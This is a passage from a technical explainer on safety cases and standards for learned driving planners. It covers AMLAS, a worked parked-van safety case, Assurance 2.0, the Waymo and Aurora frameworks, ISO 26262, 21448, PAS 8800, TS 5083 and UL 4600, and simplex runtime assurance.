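| Deployment | The requirements still hold once the network runs in the vehicle | Tests on the vehicle's own computer, monitoring in service |

The scoping stage assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the vehicle. If the hazard analysis left out hidden pedestrians, a flawless AMLAS case would leave them out too.

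In the stop-sign example, the developers check the data and find images from Germany, with signs that do not exist on British roads, and too few images of heavy rain. They remove the foreign signs and add synthetic rain. For verification, they increase the amount of simulated fog until the network fails. A mathematical proof can show that fog below a certain level does not change the network's answer, but only for the images in the verification set, and such proofs do not yet scale to many of the large networks that industry uses. Deployment can also reduce accuracy, because compressing the network to fit the car's computer rounds its weights, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

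AMLAS suits perception networks better than planning networks. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own training data as it drives, so the assessor has no fixed data set to check for balance or completeness and must instead examine the simulator, the reward and the way the policy explores. One team applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. They found it significantly challenging to set the scope and requirements, because clinicians first had to define unsafe treatment.

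*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts all six stages to reinforcement learning. Its test case is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, colliding with obstacles or spending too long in unsafe zones. This task is very different from driving in street traffic, but developers of learned planners can use the adapted stages as a template.

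### A worked case for the parked van

Suppose the car's planner considers 64 candidate trajectories in each cycle. The policy network generates 63, and the last is a hand-written trajectory that approaches slowly, so that a safe option is always available. The value network scores all 64, and the car follows the one with the best score. All the numbers are invented.

The requirement on the vehicle comes from the earlier stopping inequality. The calculation still uses 10 metres of warning and braking at 6 m/s², but now includes half a second for the system to respond and the brakes to build up force. The highest safe speed is then about 30 km/h, so passing the van at 28 or 20 km/h meets the requirement, but passing at 35 km/h does not.

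The threshold for the network comes from a risk allowance. Say the acceptance criterion permits one collision of this kind per 5 million km. The developers give half the allowance to perception and braking and half to the planner, which leaves the planner one collision per 10 million km. The car passes ten hidden spaces per kilometre, and in one pass out of 100,000 somebody steps out at the critical moment. If every such moment ends in a collision when the car is too fast, and none does otherwise, the share *f* of passes that are too fast has to satisfy

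10 × 10⁻⁵ × *f* ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *f* ≤ 0.001

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The car poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD |
| Context | Mapped city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, no snow, one software version |
| Hazard | The car passes a hidden space too fast to stop for someone who steps out |
| Vehicle-level goal | At most one such collision per 5 million km |
| Strategy | Split the allowance equally between the planner and the rest of the car |
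| Assumptions | Ten hidden spaces per km; one critical step-out per 100,000 passes; 10 metres of warning |
| Network-level goal | The value network's top-scoring candidate is too fast in at most 0.1% of passes |
| Solution 1 | 8,000 simulated passes, of which at most three are too fast |
| Solution 2 | Predicted against actual returns for the winning candidates |
| Solution 3 | Approach speeds logged on real streets |

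Three failures in 8,000 passes put *f* below 0.1% with 95% statistical confidence. With no failures, about 3,000 passes would be enough. Both figures assume that the passes are independent and represent the streets of the ODD. If the simulator repeats 40 street layouts with small variations, 8,000 passes provide much less evidence than 8,000 independent passes would.

### Assurance 2.0 and its treatment of doubt

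The case above looks complete, and a reader who wanted to approve it easily could. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is supposed to make such approval harder. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. They record each defeater in the case and either answer it or openly accept it as a residual risk.

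Assurance 2.0 also restricts each step of the argument to one of five types. In the worked case, going from "no unreasonable risk" to a collision rate is concretion, which makes an abstract claim specific. Splitting the allowance is decomposition, and deriving 0.1% is calculation. Replacing a claim about real streets with one about simulated streets is substitution, and attaching the test results is evidence incorporation. A step may need a side claim to justify it, as the substitution needs the claim that the simulated streets are representative.

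The goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. Four defeaters of the worked case show that this is a very high standard for street driving.

An accurate value network would fail the requirement. In DriveRL's reward, a collision can carry a penalty of 2.4 points. With that penalty and one critical step-out per 100,000 passes, the average penalty for passing at 35 km/h is 0.000024 points, which almost any reward for arriving sooner outweighs. The developers can address this by making step-outs much more common in training, say one in 20 passes, which raises the average penalty to 0.12 points. They then have to retrain the network and repeat the tests. The retrained network no longer predicts returns on real streets, so Solution 2 has to use returns from the training simulator. The car may also crawl past every parked vehicle, and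 the safety case needs a further goal to limit that.

Another defeater is a mismatch in the number of candidates. If the engineers ran the simulations with 8 candidates to save time, the results are weak evidence about a car that chooses among 64, because a larger search encounters more of the network's errors. The engineers can answer this by repeating the tests with 64 candidates and recording that number in the context, so that anyone who changes it knows the evidence no longer applies.

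The assumption of 10 metres' warning is more troublesome. The Waymo car in Santa Monica approached at 27 km/h, a speed this case would have allowed, and still hit the child who came out from between stopped vehicles. With 5 metres of warning, the highest safe speed falls to about 19 km/h, so even the 20 km/h candidate is too fast. The developers could measure warning distances on the streets of the ODD and make the permitted speed depend on them. They would still have to accept some risk, since someone can always step out within the car's stopping distance.

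Finally, people may step out more often than once in 100,000 passes, particularly near schools. A rate ten times higher would lower the threshold to 0.01% and require about 30,000 simulated passes without a failure. The calculation also assumes that speeding and step-outs are unrelated, but the network may speed most often on the streets where children cross. The developers can check the step-out rate in fleet data. If the assumed rate is right, 100,000 km of driving, which contains about a million passes, should include about ten critical step-outs. Until they have this data, they could cap the speed near schools or remove those streets from the ODD at school times.

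### What published cases for learned driving contain

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the British company Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end driving system. They divide the top claim by phase of development (requirements, testing, service after launch) and then into 15 stages. Each stage has sub-claims about people, machines, methods, materials and environment, along with the checks on each, for a total of at least 150 branches.

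The paper presents three parts of the resulting case. The part on requirements lists documents such as the ODD definition and the change log, with review and audit reports to confirm their quality. It also requires a report that scores the training and test data sets. The part on testing includes the CVs of the test manager, developers and other staff, and a report that each person is suitably qualified. For the period after launch, the evidence is documented procedures and audits of them. This evidence matters, because unqualified testers produce unreliable tests. But none of the three parts contains a driving result, so a company could supply all of the evidence and still have a network that passes parked vans at 35 km/h.

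Yu and colleagues' safety case for SimLingo, which takes passengers' instructions, deals more directly with behaviour. In their hazard analysis, they combine five functions of the system with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes or reversing, and work out what happens if each function fails in each situation. They also add "safe events", the expected outcomes of harmless instructions, because a car that refused every instruction would pass a test that only checked whether it refused dangerous ones. Whether an instruction is dangerous depends heavily on the situation, so someone has to label instructions as safe or dangerous in context.

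The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context restricts this to a simulator in which other road users behave randomly. For each goal at the bottom of the tree, the procedure is to search the system's existing documentation for evidence. This search can only find tests that the developers already chose to run. The paper reports no new measurement of how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction, which is the most important number for this argument.

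A 2024 safety case by Mithila Sivakumar and colleagues covers the reinforcement-learning component of a small research vehicle made by Quanser. Yu and colleagues class it among the hand-built cases for learned driving, and note that such cases do not cover hazards from passengers' instructions. Arguments about one component of a laboratory vehicle give little support to claims about a full-size car in traffic. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Sivakumar also looks at using software to write such cases, and argues that gaps in the literature hinder thorough safety assurance.

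### Waymo's and Aurora's frameworks

Waymo has published much more about the structure of its safety case than about the contents. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". It sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, and operational hazards come from running the service, for instance when a malicious person gets into a car. The speed past a parked van belongs to the behavioural layer, and the paper mentions limiting speed near hidden areas as one possible safeguard.

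Waymo classifies each behavioural acceptance criterion by five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts the conflict or responds to someone else
- whether the criterion concerns obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to totals

The grid helps expose gaps. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, for example, cover how a fault-free car responds to another road user's surprising move. If such a test starts with the car already doing 35 km/h beside the van, it measures the braking but not the decision to drive at 35, so another method has to cover that decision.

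Reviewers then carry out a "case credibility assessment" of the argument. Working from the top down, they check whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the main claim. Working from the bottom up, they check whether each method produces rigorous evidence and covers enough situations. They also check that the company follows its procedures in practice.

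*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Vulnerabilities and the harm an attack could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
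| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, against a reference model of driver behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in driving data |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
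| High-severity assessment | Scenarios with high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible effect |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
| Field safety | New risks from cars in service |

Each method has an owner who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit the mileage, choose the cities or introduce the software gradually. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company later compares its predictions with data from the road.

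The paper leaves out all the targets, because Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on the measures first. Outsiders can see what Waymo examines but cannot tell by how much a release passed. The criteria also apply mostly to the vehicle as a whole. System safety includes causes inside components, but the paper gives no example of a requirement on a neural network. A method like AMLAS could extend the argument from these criteria down to the network, but the published material does not make clear whether Waymo does something similar.

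Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published its safety case framework as a GSN tree. The top claim breaks down into five goals: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, it is fail-safe when something breaks, it is continuously improving, it is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. The public version contains the claims but not the test results that would support them.

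### Confirmation bias and the problem of confidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Developers often write them after the design is finished, when they have an incentive to collect favourable findings and leave out the rest. Favarò and colleagues accept this, and respond first by publishing the method, which makes it harder to change the criteria quietly later. Waymo also sets its targets before each evaluation. A team that did not develop or run the evaluation methods writes the case, the owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

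These measures probably reduce the bias of individual engineers. They do less to counter an interest that everyone in the company shares, since all the reviewers work for Waymo. Outsiders also can't check that a target stayed fixed if they never learn what it was.

Defeaters are the other reply, but they work only if someone seriously looks for them. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and how to handle defeaters in practice among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Their published tables for Wayve have columns for sub-claims, evidence and checks on the evidence, but none for defeaters. Bringing in people who gain nothing from approval may help. In the worked case, the doubt about warning distance came from a collision that federal investigators had documented.

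Putting a number on confidence is harder still. Suppose the top claim depends on ten sub-claims, and an assessor gives each a 95% chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 60%. If the assessor does not know how the doubts are related, that probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The 95% is also a guess for a sub-claim like "the simulated streets represent the real ones".

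Chen and colleagues discuss work by Yi Dong and colleagues that tries to improve on this by attaching reliability figures to learned components. People still have to fill in its templates by hand, and Dong and colleagues do not fully explore how the figures would contribute to a safety case for the whole vehicle. Chen and colleagues use qualitative checks, which they consider insufficient for complex evidence. At Waymo, Favarò and colleagues combine the twelve results by judgement and write that adding up all the risks numerically "is not currently achievable".

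That seems more honest than giving a single percentage. The worked case can justify 95% confidence in the simulated passes because they are a countable sample. No comparable sample exists for the claim that the developers have thought of every important hazard. Waymo expects outcomes such as collision counts to provide high confidence only after years of driving, so the decision to launch has to rely on judgement about the claims that are hardest to measure.

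## What the technical standards ask of a learned planner

Five documents matter most to the maker of a learned planner. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes four of them, and the American standards body UL publishes the fifth. None is binding by itself, though regulators may give them legal weight.

| Document | Main concern | Published edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Second, 2018 |
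| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as built but are not good enough | First, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | First, December 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of the whole automated driving system | First, 2025 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the vehicle and everything it depends on | Third, 2023 |

The letters PAS and TS mark documents that ISO issues before there is enough experience or agreement for a full standard.

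In the worked case for the parked van, the requirement is that the value network's top-scoring candidate is too fast in at most 0.1% of passes. A developer applying the five documents to that requirement must do different work for each.

### ISO 26262: faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers pair each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination in three respects:

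- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises on most drives)
- controllability, from C0 (people can easily prevent the harm) to C3 (they mostly cannot)

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D. If none of the three ratings is zero, the sum of their digits gives the level: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

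Suppose a fault makes the planner pass parked vans at 50 km/h. A pedestrian could die (S3), a city car passes parked vehicles on almost every trip (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to brake (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so preventing this is an ASIL D requirement. An analyst who described the situation more narrowly, as passing a van while someone steps out, might choose E2 and arrive at ASIL B. ISO 26262 warns against describing situations so narrowly that the level drops, but it leaves the analyst to judge how narrow a description can be.

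ASIL D sets a strict hardware target, usually less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The level also determines how rigorously developers have to specify, review and test software.

Much of this applies directly to the computer that runs a value network. One flipped bit in memory can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits, so the hardware has to detect such errors. Developers also have to make sure the car runs the weights they released and that the scores arrive in time.

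A network can be wrong without any fault. ISO 26262 treats a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. If the chips work, the code is correct and the weights are the ones that training produced, there is no such condition, but the network may still wrongly rate 35 km/h highest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, a working draft for the next edition, explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope.

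The 0.1% requirement would look far too lenient as an ASIL D target. With ten hidden spaces per kilometre and an average speed of 25 km/h, it allows the vehicle to pass one of them too fast every four hours. This rate is acceptable in the worked case only because people so rarely step out at the critical moment.

The software rules of ISO 26262 are also poorly suited to neural networks. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain why for networks that detect obstacles on railway tracks, and their reasons apply equally to planners. One reason is that a network's weights can't be traced to its requirements. Another is that developers normally measure test coverage by how much of the code their tests run. A network performs much the same operations for every input, so one arbitrary test can cover most of its code and reveal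 almost nothing.

A partial remedy is to divide the ODD into many small pieces, such as narrow streets with parked vans at dusk, and write and test a requirement for each. Even so, Thomas and Conrad expect a network on its own to reach only roughly QM, or perhaps the first integrity level above it.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 will apply for a while. Its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), passed a review in 2024 without changes. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists AI among the topics for the third edition and gives 2027 as the earliest release date. Comments on the second working draft closed in March 2026, and the draft still has to pass committee and national votes, so a 2027 release now seems optimistic.

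### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

If a network cannot reach ASIL D, its developers can try to split the requirement between the network and a more conventional component. ISO 26262 calls this decomposition.

1. Start from the original requirement and its level. Here, the car must never pass a hidden space faster than it can stop (ASIL D).
2. Write one requirement for each component, strong enough to satisfy the original by itself. The neural planner must never choose a trajectory that is too fast. The checker, a separate component that accepts or rejects the planner's trajectory, must reject every trajectory that is too fast and trigger a fallback.
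3. Choose a permitted pair of levels from the table below.
4. Show that the components are independent. No single cause may defeat both, and a failure in one may not spread to the other.
5. Integrate and test the combination at the original level, ASIL D.

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
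| A | A and QM |

If the planner is rated QM, the only permitted way to split an ASIL D requirement between the planner and the checker is to rate the checker at ASIL D. The checker then has to meet the whole requirement by itself. The 0.1% figure becomes the rate at which the checker has to intervene, about once every four hours, which is a nuisance but not a danger if the fallback works.

The benefit of a checker depends heavily on whether it fails independently of the planner. Suppose the planner proposes to go too fast in one pass out of 1,000, and the checker misses 1% of those proposals for unrelated reasons. Then one pass in 100,000 is too fast. If 10% of the planner's mistakes come from a perception error that also makes the checker miss them, about one pass in 9,200 is too fast. ISO 26262 requires developers to analyse such shared causes, though it does not calculate integrity levels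 from probabilities like these.

A split is invalid in any of these situations:

- The checker looks only for collisions with visible objects. It cannot meet the original requirement alone, because the pedestrian is behind the van.
- Both components rely on the same map of hidden areas, and the software that produces the map falls short of ASIL D.
- The checker is a copy of the planner's network. Copies contain the same mistakes, and a second network trained on the same recordings may well share many of them.
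- Both components run on one processor without protection, so an overloaded planner can delay the checker.
- The checker meets ASIL D, but the fallback it triggers does not.

Even a valid split protects only against faults. A hand-written checker might assume that pedestrians enter the road at walking pace. Developers can implement that assumption to ASIL D, with flawless code on fault-tolerant hardware, and the car will still be going too fast when a child runs into the road.

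### ISO 21448: danger without a fault

ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses the risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, if the developers asked for the wrong thing, or in the performance, if the system does the right thing too unreliably. A triggering condition is the feature of a driving scenario that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour.

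*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) analyses a situation very similar to the parked van, in which an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict the behaviour of people it cannot see, because the specification omitted hidden areas where someone might be standing. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. To address this, developers can add hidden areas to the vehicle's model of its surroundings and require the vehicle to be able to respond to hidden road users.

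A value network can rate 35 km/h highest because of either kind of insufficiency. The insufficiency is in the specification if the network has accurately learned the badly scaled reward of the worked case, and in the network's performance if it overrates a rare manoeuvre such as a late swerve. More data of the same kind may correct the overrating but will not fix the reward.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas.

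| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the car passes the van at 28 km/h with 10 metres of warning | Area 4: an unusual street that the car happens to handle well |
| Hazardous | Area 2: the same pass with 5 metres of warning | Area 3: a reflection makes hidden ground look empty, and nobody has thought of this |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting the ODD. They look for scenarios in area 3 through road driving, varied simulation and analysis (ISO 34502 provides a framework for choosing test scenarios). They then have to argue that the remaining risk from both areas is acceptable, which is much harder for area 3 because nobody can list the scenarios in it.

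Learned planners complicate this scheme because whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the planner as well as the street. The same pass can be safe when the planner compares 8 candidates and hazardous when it compares 64. Retraining can also move a scenario from area 1 to area 2, even if nothing on the road changes. A list of known safe scenarios is therefore valid only for one software version and one set of search settings.

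### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements and data for the network

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts both earlier standards to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards and applies once vehicle engineers have assigned a safety requirement to an AI component. It covers AI that performs a driving function or serves as a safety mechanism, including a safety network that vetoes trajectories. As quoted by Nolte and colleagues, it defines an AI model as a construct that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition includes a value network but excludes a planner made entirely of hand-written rules.

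Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets out what developers have to do at each stage:

- refine the requirement until they can test it on the AI component, and justify each refinement
- analyse the data for gaps that could lead to a violation, and write data requirements to prevent them
- give every test a pass criterion, and look for behaviour that nobody intended
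- report any conditions in which the component falls short to the engineers responsible for the vehicle
- identify differences between the development environment and the car's computer that could affect safety

The results become evidence in an assurance argument for the AI component, which the developers have to re-evaluate while the vehicle is in service.

For the value network, refinement might begin with a margin:

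*m* = (highest score among acceptable candidates) − (highest score among candidates that are too fast)

The network chooses an acceptable speed whenever *m* is positive, so the requirement becomes *m* > 0 in at least 99.9% of passes. The network's average error would be a poor substitute, because adding 1 to every score makes the average error large but leaves *m* unchanged. But an error of only 0.03 on a single candidate can make the car go too fast if the correct margin is 0.02.

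Carrying out the last duty in the list would expose the mismatch in the number of candidates in the worked case. Ordinary change control should catch it too, but only if somebody realises that the number affects safety.

Hawkins demonstrates the method on the same stop-sign detector that illustrated AMLAS. Most published examples also concern perception, and several of their steps have no clear equivalent for planning.

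| Question | Stop-sign detector | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right answer? | There is a sign at a certain place in the image, or there is not | Several speeds may be acceptable, and the value of each depends on later driving |
| Where do the training labels come from? | Trained staff draw boxes, and somebody checks a random sample | The training target includes the network's own estimate |
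| What is a balanced data set? | Equal numbers of examples for each type of sign | There are no obvious categories, and the mix changes as the policy changes |
| Do errors affect later inputs? | Very little within a few frames | Yes, because the chosen speed determines the next situation |
| How do developers measure success? | Mean average precision, a common measure for detectors | There is no equally common measure, and average error can mislead |

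PAS 8800 gives planner developers limited help with these questions. Its section on deriving requirements for machine learning deals with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. ISO also says that the document does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A developer can extend the stop-sign example to a planner by analogy, but then has to defend the analogy in the safety case.

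ISO is already replacing ISO PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part PAS. In October it registered the first two parts of a full standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts can add detail for machine learning. Work on two supporting DIN reports began in June 2026. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* would be an obvious place for a worked planning example, and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* could propose a measure for value networks.

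### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600: the whole vehicle

The value network's 0.1% came from a collision limit for the whole car. ISO/TS 5083 is the document that covers such limits, for Level 4 systems and for Level 3 systems, where a human has to take over on request. According to its final draft, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), developers define the driving feature, choose criteria for acceptable risk and derive safety requirements from them. They then design, verify and validate the system and continue to manage its safety in service. An annex on AI applies PAS 8800 to automated driving.

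In the worked case, the developers would here set the limit of one collision per 5 million km and give half of it to the planner. The draft includes one example of validation by calculating collision rates and another of collecting evidence for injury-risk assumptions about matters outside the ADS. The assumption that someone steps out once in 100,000 passes is one of these, because it concerns pedestrians and no test of the network can confirm it.

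TS 5083 exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when ISO published it. This exemption covers many of the systems that carry passengers today, although their makers can still choose to follow TS 5083. The draft defines a safety case as an argument that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety". Read literally, this claim is weaker than UL 4600's claim that the system is safe.

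UL 4600 focuses on the safety argument itself. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes the standard as covering the vehicle, infrastructure and company processes, with guidance on software tools and safety culture. The standard lists common pitfalls and topics, including machine learning and planning, that a safety case must address. An independent assessor checks the safety case. Developers also need safety performance indicators, measurements that show when part of the argument is no longer true.

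For the 0.1% requirement, the developers would have to explain why their simulator is accurate enough to count passes that are too fast, and what happens if the map leaves out a parking bay. They would also have to defend the reward, since UL 4600 gives no reason to treat it as just an engineering setting. But the standard sets no maximum for the collision rate or the share of passes that are too fast, so a company can cover every topic in the standard and still choose a weak target, unless the assessor objects.

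The SAE paper recommends using the two documents together, with UL 4600 for the structure of the argument and TS 5083 for design and validation. This seems sensible, but it does not provide a method for deriving a margin between two scores from collisions per kilometre. Nolte and colleagues write that good safety measures for whole vehicles are a subject of active research and remain difficult to break down into pass criteria for tests.

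### Does AI need its own standards?

Supporters of AI-specific standards argue that the older standards fit neural networks poorly. According to the SAE paper, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient from Level 3 upwards. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher whom Nolte and colleagues cite, says that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the traditional process in which every level of specification has a matching level of tests.

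Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, think current standards separate AI from other software too sharply. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open road, where no developer can foresee every situation, and that this affects hand-written planners too. They want developers to first analyse hazards in the vehicle's behaviour, without assuming any particular technology. Developers would then treat faults, functional insufficiencies and AI errors as possible causes of the same hazardous behaviour. But they accept that neural networks bring their own risks, such as large changes in output after small changes in input.

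They also object to the confusion over what counts as AI. They read the European Union's AI Act as defining the term so broadly that it could include any sufficiently complex rule-based system, whereas PAS 8800 excludes such systems. A complex rule-based planner could therefore count as AI under the Act but not under PAS 8800.

The number of documents is a practical problem too. Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) listed five documents with material on AI for carmakers to consider, three of them specific to road vehicles. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes another planned document, for all industries, with guidance that includes using conventional safety functions to guard an AI system. In a 2024 presentation, *Evolution of Functional Safety*, the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA asked how developers should manage "dependencies, synergies and even conflicts" between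 related standards.

The parked van example gives both sides some support. If the developers replaced the value network with Autoware's hand-written rule, they would still need to know how much warning the car gets and how often people step out. These are problems of driving on open roads, and a separate AI standard does not help with them. But the replacement would remove the badly scaled reward, the training targets that contain the network's own estimates, and the errors that a larger search uncovers. General software rules are unlikely to help an engineer find any of these.

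PAS 8800 leaves hazards to the vehicle-level standards and concentrates on data, training and testing. The weak point is the handover between vehicle engineers and network developers. Nolte and colleagues criticise PAS 8800 for requiring a traceable link between vehicle-level and AI-specific safety without providing a method for building one. For example, the engineers could set a sound speed limit for driving near areas the car cannot see, and the developers could achieve a very small average error, without anyone showing that an error this small keeps the car below the limit.

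## Runtime assurance: switching from a learned planner to a trusted fallback

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and overriding it before it can enter an unsafe state. With it, a car can be safe even if its learned planner can't be traced to a specification. The safety case has to show that a simpler mechanism stops every choice that would leave the car without a safe way out, which is usually easier than showing that the network never makes such a choice. The best-known design is the simplex architecture, in which a switch passes control from an unverified controller to a trusted fallback.

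### Sha's original design

Engineers first developed simplex to upgrade control and radar systems safely while the systems were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a tested improvement because the last change to its control code had shut the process down. The usual protection, three identical computers that vote, does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one.

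Sha and colleagues' alternative lets new software control a physical system as long as it keeps the system within safe limits. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum (a pole that topples unless its base keeps moving) while audience members rewrote the control program and inserted bugs. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

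The design has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. In a car, this is the learned planner.
- The fallback is simpler and less capable, and its developers have verified it.
- The decision logic determines in every cycle which of the two controls the system.

Sha explains the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one, because a short program can check whether the fast one's output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the data instead.

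A trajectory is harder to check than a sorted list, since nobody can say for certain which trajectories are correct. The decision logic therefore tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed command, which is easier to check. If it could, the command gets "the benefit of doubt". Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in ways that leave the secondary one able to take over. Crenshaw (2008) describes simplex more broadly as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

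### The recoverable set and the safety proof

Let *s* be the state of the car and everything around it, *a* an action, and *w* a disturbance such as a slippery patch or another driver's move. One cycle later, the state is *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*). The fallback chooses the action β(*s*). A set *R* of states is recoverable if it has two properties:

1. No state in *R* is a collision.
2. If the car is in *R* and the fallback acts for one cycle, the car is still in *R*, whatever the disturbance.

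*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a small rover as an example. Its fallback brakes as hard as it can, so the rover is in *R* whenever its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The decision logic accepts the planner's action only if *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) lies in *R* for every possible disturbance. Otherwise the fallback acts. The proof that the car never collides is by induction:

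- The car starts in *R*.
- Suppose the car is in *R* at the beginning of a cycle. If the decision logic accepts the planner's action, it has already checked that the next state is in *R*. If it rejects the action, the fallback acts, and property 2 keeps the car in *R*.
- The car is therefore in *R* in every cycle, and no state in *R* is a collision.

The proof does not depend on how the planner works. Even if a random number generator proposed the actions, the car would not hit anything, though it would make no useful progress. The proof also still holds after the network is retrained, unlike most evidence about a network.

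For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 20.5 metres ahead. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. For each proposed action, the decision logic adds the distance the car would cover during the cycle to the distance the fallback would then need to stop the car.

| Proposed action | Distance in the cycle | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Total | Decision |
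|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 1.50 m | 15.0 m/s | 18.75 m | 20.25 m | Accept |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.51 m | 15.2 m/s | 19.25 m | 20.76 m | Reject |

If the car holds its speed, the obstacle is 19 metres away in the next cycle. Holding speed again would still need 20.25 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² would need 19.24 metres, so the decision logic rejects both. The planner has to brake at about 5 m/s², or the fallback takes over. A good planner would have slowed down much earlier, but the rule permits any driving that leaves the fallback able to avoid a collision, however unpleasant for the passengers.

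### What the proof assumes

The example leaves a margin of 25 centimetres, so small errors matter. The table gives the collision speed when one assumption is false. Except in the first row, the car holds its speed for one cycle and then brakes.

| Assumption | Violation | Collision speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts in *R* | The obstacle first appears 15 m ahead, and the car brakes at once | 24 km/h |
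| The car knows its state | The obstacle is 1 m closer than measured | 11 km/h |
| The model of the car is right | A wet road limits braking to 5 m/s² | 21 km/h |
| The switch acts on time | The fallback starts one cycle late | 14 km/h |
| Disturbances stay within their limits | The obstacle is a van that begins to reverse at 1 m/s | 19 km/h (closing speed) |

The check must also cover the motion within each cycle, because a car could hit something between two safe states. The engineers must have listed every kind of unsafe state. If they listed only collisions with things ahead, the proof does not rule out a stop that causes a rear-end collision.

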